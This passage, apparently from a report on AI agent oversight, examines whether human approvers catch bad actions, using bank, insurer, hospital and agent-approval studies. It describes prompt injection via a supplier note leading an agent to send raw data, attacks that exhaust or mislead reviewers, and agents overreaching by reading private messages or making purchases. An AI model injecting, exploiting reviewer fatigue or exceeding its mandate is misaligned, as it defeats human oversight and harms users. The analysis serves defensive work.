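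Schrock's format has no such route at present. A harmonised standard must come from one of three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, after a request from the Commission. An IETF draft can't qualify by itself, even if many companies adopt it, and NIST's planned guide will be voluntary. One of the European bodies could build on Schrock's work, but that standard would support only duties already in the Act. It wouldn't require human approval of the $2.4 million wire, because the Act doesn't class payment agents as high-risk.

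## Do people catch errors when they approve?

The laws and formats covered so far mostly rely on approvers to refuse bad actions. But sometimes the screen misstates the action or hides its effect, so even a careful approver signs the wrong thing. At other times the screen is accurate, but the approver doesn't examine it. A better display helps with misleading screens but much less with inattention, because a signature looks the same whether or not the approver read anything.

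### Citibank's three approvals

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

According to the trial court's findings of February 2021, the bank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a full repayment and diverted the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to fill in three fields, but the employee who entered the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry and a senior manager approved it. All three believed one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but didn't give the amount, and the staff expected some money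 to leave because they were paying interest.

An action object like the one in Schrock's format, listing the amount and the recipients, would probably have exposed the mistake, since anyone expecting $7.8 million would notice $894 million. Display binding alone would not have helped, because the screen accurately showed the settings entered by staff, who misunderstood what those settings would do. Citibank needed a rule that approvers see the outcome, meaning how much money leaves the bank and who gets it.

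Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022. The reversal changed who could keep the money but did not change the account of the failed approvals.

### Bybit's false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign before funds could leave the wallet. The thieves had tampered with the web interface the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the data they signed handed over control of the wallet. Every signature was genuine, and more signers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same interface.

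Display binding is meant to counter this kind of attack, but it works only if the thieves don't also control the software that certifies the display. Schrock's requirement for a second, independent screen would therefore have mattered more. That screen would have needed to show the type of action as well as the amount and beneficiary, because a change in who controls a wallet may look harmless if the approver sees only an amount and an address.

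Agents cause similar confusion on a smaller scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 cases, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 cases, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

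### How much a better display helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much people gain from seeing more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

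Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
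| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Schrock's format guarantees roughly the display in the second row, which shows the exact action. People who saw that display still approved more than four in ten bad requests. They approved fewer when they also saw the user's instructions and the history. The gain from the last addition, a statement of the combined effect, is uncertain, because the researchers' 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two displays.

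In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, language models caught 98% of attack examples when they read an accurate approval card. People did much worse, though in different scenarios. The gap is still a reason not to treat simulated approvers as a guide to how people behave.

Real approvers may also do worse than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were bad, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

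### Signing without looking

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, signed these rejections in batches. An algorithm compared each test or procedure with the diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatches to a doctor to deny. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

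Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was wrong to describe it as a way to reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care.

An error made this way is unlikely to come to light, because Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. One patient, a physician, challenged the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test. ProPublica later reported that in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a separate part of its business, patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures don't measure the batch system, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

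Signed approval records could have made the batch signing easier to detect, but would not have stopped it, since the doctors did sign. A display hash would show whether the patient's file was on the screen, and the time between opening and signing a request would show how long the doctor had to read it. The US rule for opioid prescriptions goes further and prevents doctors from signing for several patients at once.

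Drug safety alerts show that even conscientious people dismiss many warnings when they see them often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct, though. In outpatient care, where clinicians overrode about half of alerts, Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts have good reason to dismiss alerts quickly, but they then also dismiss alerts about real dangers.

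Automation bias also leads people to miss errors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of decision-support software and found that wrong advice made users 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision than people who had no advice. Experience protects people only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

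An approver who reads an agent's recommendation before looking at the evidence is in much the same position as those radiologists.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on people approving agents' actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

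The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that automated check. Mistakes in the test environment also had no consequences for the testers, so a treasurer approving a $2.4 million wire would presumably take more care. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is low enough that a bank or hospital should measure its own approvers before relying on them.

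In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or opted out of further requests about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

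In a smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that gave no sign of failure. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident, usually because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Some saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

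A forged invoice is more like a hidden defect than a visible failure, because the payment format is valid, the amount matches the invoice and the screen shows no warning.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a study of 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In another task, a participant accepted a log that showed the agent putting three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

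The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

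### When approval weakens accountability

NIST argued in August 2026 that relying too heavily on human approval can defeat its purpose. It compared the problem to an attack on phone-based login, in which a criminal who has stolen a password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner presses "approve" to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission teaches its user the same habit, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to get the work done.

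Organisations add approval steps partly to show later who accepted an action. NIST argues that habitual clicking undermines this accountability as well as safety. If Jordan Chen approves 400 payments in an afternoon, the last signature is as valid as the first. The company can hold Chen responsible for the last payment, but Chen may never have actually decided whether it should be made.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly warned in 2025 that users would face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. Attackers could exploit this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

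Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms, for instance in courts and welfare agencies, and concluded that people are largely unable to provide that oversight. He argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who has the final say. When the system fails, that official takes the blame rather than the agency's leaders or the software's supplier.

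Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan. A company applying this to its treasury would first test whether approvers catch forged invoices, and only then count their approval as a control.

His argument applies better to a judge, who has no way to look up the right answer when given a defendant's risk score, than to a treasurer, who can check a new bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related point that human approval is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing. Chen's approval is more meaningful if Chen checks a source that the agent didn't supply.

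An ineffective approval step isn't necessarily worse than none. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped some dangerous commands. The step does harm when the organisation relaxes other controls because of it, which is the risk Green describes.

### Twenty requests a day or 2,000

A simple calculation shows how much the number of requests matters. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed payments are wrong, and that an approver catches 80% of the errors when handling 20 requests a day but 10% when handling 2,000. All three figures are assumptions, although the testers' results in the Anthropic experiment make the 10% plausible.

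| | 20 requests a day | 2,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 0.2 a day | 20 a day |
| Assumed catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong payments caught | 0.16 a day | 2 a day |
| Wrong payments sent | 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days | 18 a day |

The number of requests rises 100-fold, and the number of wrong payments sent rises 450-fold. If the catch rate had stayed at 80%, four wrong payments a day would have gone out instead of 18.

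Lack of time alone makes it unlikely that approvers will catch errors at a steady rate. An approver who handles 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day without a break has about 14 seconds for each. The volunteers who did best in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically took 33 seconds.

Now suppose that the agent still proposes 2,000 payments a day but software selects 20 of them for a person to review, and the approver's catch rate returns to 80%. If the selection includes 10 of the day's 20 wrong payments, the approver catches eight of them, and 12 wrong payments go out instead of 18. Under these assumptions, reviewing 20 payments catches more errors than reviewing all 2,000 as long as the selection includes more than one in eight of the wrong payments. A random selection would include only about one in a hundred, so the benefit depends on how well the software selects.

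Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, called its capacity. After that, the share it catches falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when it saw 64% of them. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline, and he didn't test it on people. Applied to the example above with a capacity of 50, his formula would let through about 15 of the 20 wrong payments, not far from 18.

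### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Microsoft told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. Perplexity and Anthropic told NIST that approval fatigue is a central weakness.

Hospitals provide some evidence that varying the display of alerts by severity works. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. The first hospital's software displayed alerts differently depending on severity, and the second's displayed them all alike. Clinicians accepted 29% of the moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most serious alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't reflect better judgment.

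Research on agents is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a language model cleared eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached.

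The group that saw 18 requests blocked 60% of the overreach, and the group that saw ten blocked 54%, so showing people fewer and better-chosen requests had no visible benefit. Participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to matter, so Yan's results are weak evidence of how an approver would perform in the sixth hour of a shift. They suggest that removing routine requests doesn't by itself make people more sceptical of the rest.

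Software can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitoring program that tracks where each file's contents came from. When it blocked suspicious and uncertain actions by itself, the share of attack runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43% to 5%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. When the program received incomplete information about what the agent had done, completion of legitimate tasks dropped to 77%.

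But an automated check isn't human authorization. If it allows a payment, no named person has approved the payment, and the log should record that. The check therefore can't satisfy a rule that requires a person's signature, such as a doctor's on an opioid prescription. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving a plan in advance

NIST suggests another way to reduce the number of requests, which is to have a person approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions before it starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A rejected plan may not contain an error, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the difference suggests that people who approve single commands without reading them will still read a plan.

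Participants in Yan's third group set rules before the simulated day began. These rules resemble an unsigned mandate. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They received an average of about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreach. After adjustment, the share blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action.

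The rules did little because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yan can't say exactly why. People who had set rules may have felt already protected, but the design differed from the other two in several ways, and Yan recruited some members of this group later without random assignment.

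A company could avoid part of this problem by having its risk managers write firm limits instead of leaving each user to choose "ask". Plans also have a drawback even when people read them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that approving a flexible agent in advance conflicts with giving it only the access it needs, because nobody knows beforehand which steps it will take.

### A second reviewer

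Dual control depends on a second person catching what the first one missed. If two approvers each miss half of all errors, and miss them independently, only a quarter get through. But they may miss the same half if both rely on the same misleading screen, in which case the second approval catches no further errors. The three employees at Citibank all misunderstood the same program in the same way.

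Experiments support the concern. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews in a flight simulation. The crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction and to overlook a problem that the automation failed to report. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of problems they overlooked.

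Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the observed doses, and the nurses nearly always complied, but the second nurse checked independently only about 1% of the time. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect, and the researchers found no fewer errors after such checks than when one nurse worked alone.

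A person may also add little to a good automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

A second approver is most useful when they check different information from the first. For the $2.4 million wire, Chen could compare the payment with the invoice. The other approver could call the supplier before hearing Chen's conclusion or reading the agent's explanation. Schrock's format can prove that two different keys signed, but it has no standard field for what each approver checked.

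### Planted errors

A company can test whether its approvers are paying attention by planting false requests among the real ones, much as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. The drills Schrock suggests would work similarly.

Planted errors may also improve attention by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The experiments on agents did not test whether this effect extends to approving payments or prescriptions. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions measures how often physicians agree with the AI, not whether they would notice planted errors.

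If Chen receives one planted request each working day, collecting 100 results takes about five months. If Chen catches 80 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. Pooling results from several approvers would be quicker, but could hide one who approves everything.

Planted requests also add to the approvers' workload, and people may learn to recognise them. A convincing test would copy real fraud, such as a request to pay a familiar supplier with one digit of its account number changed. The payment engine must block the planted payment even if everyone approves it, so the company has to mark it in a way the engine can read but the approvers can't see.
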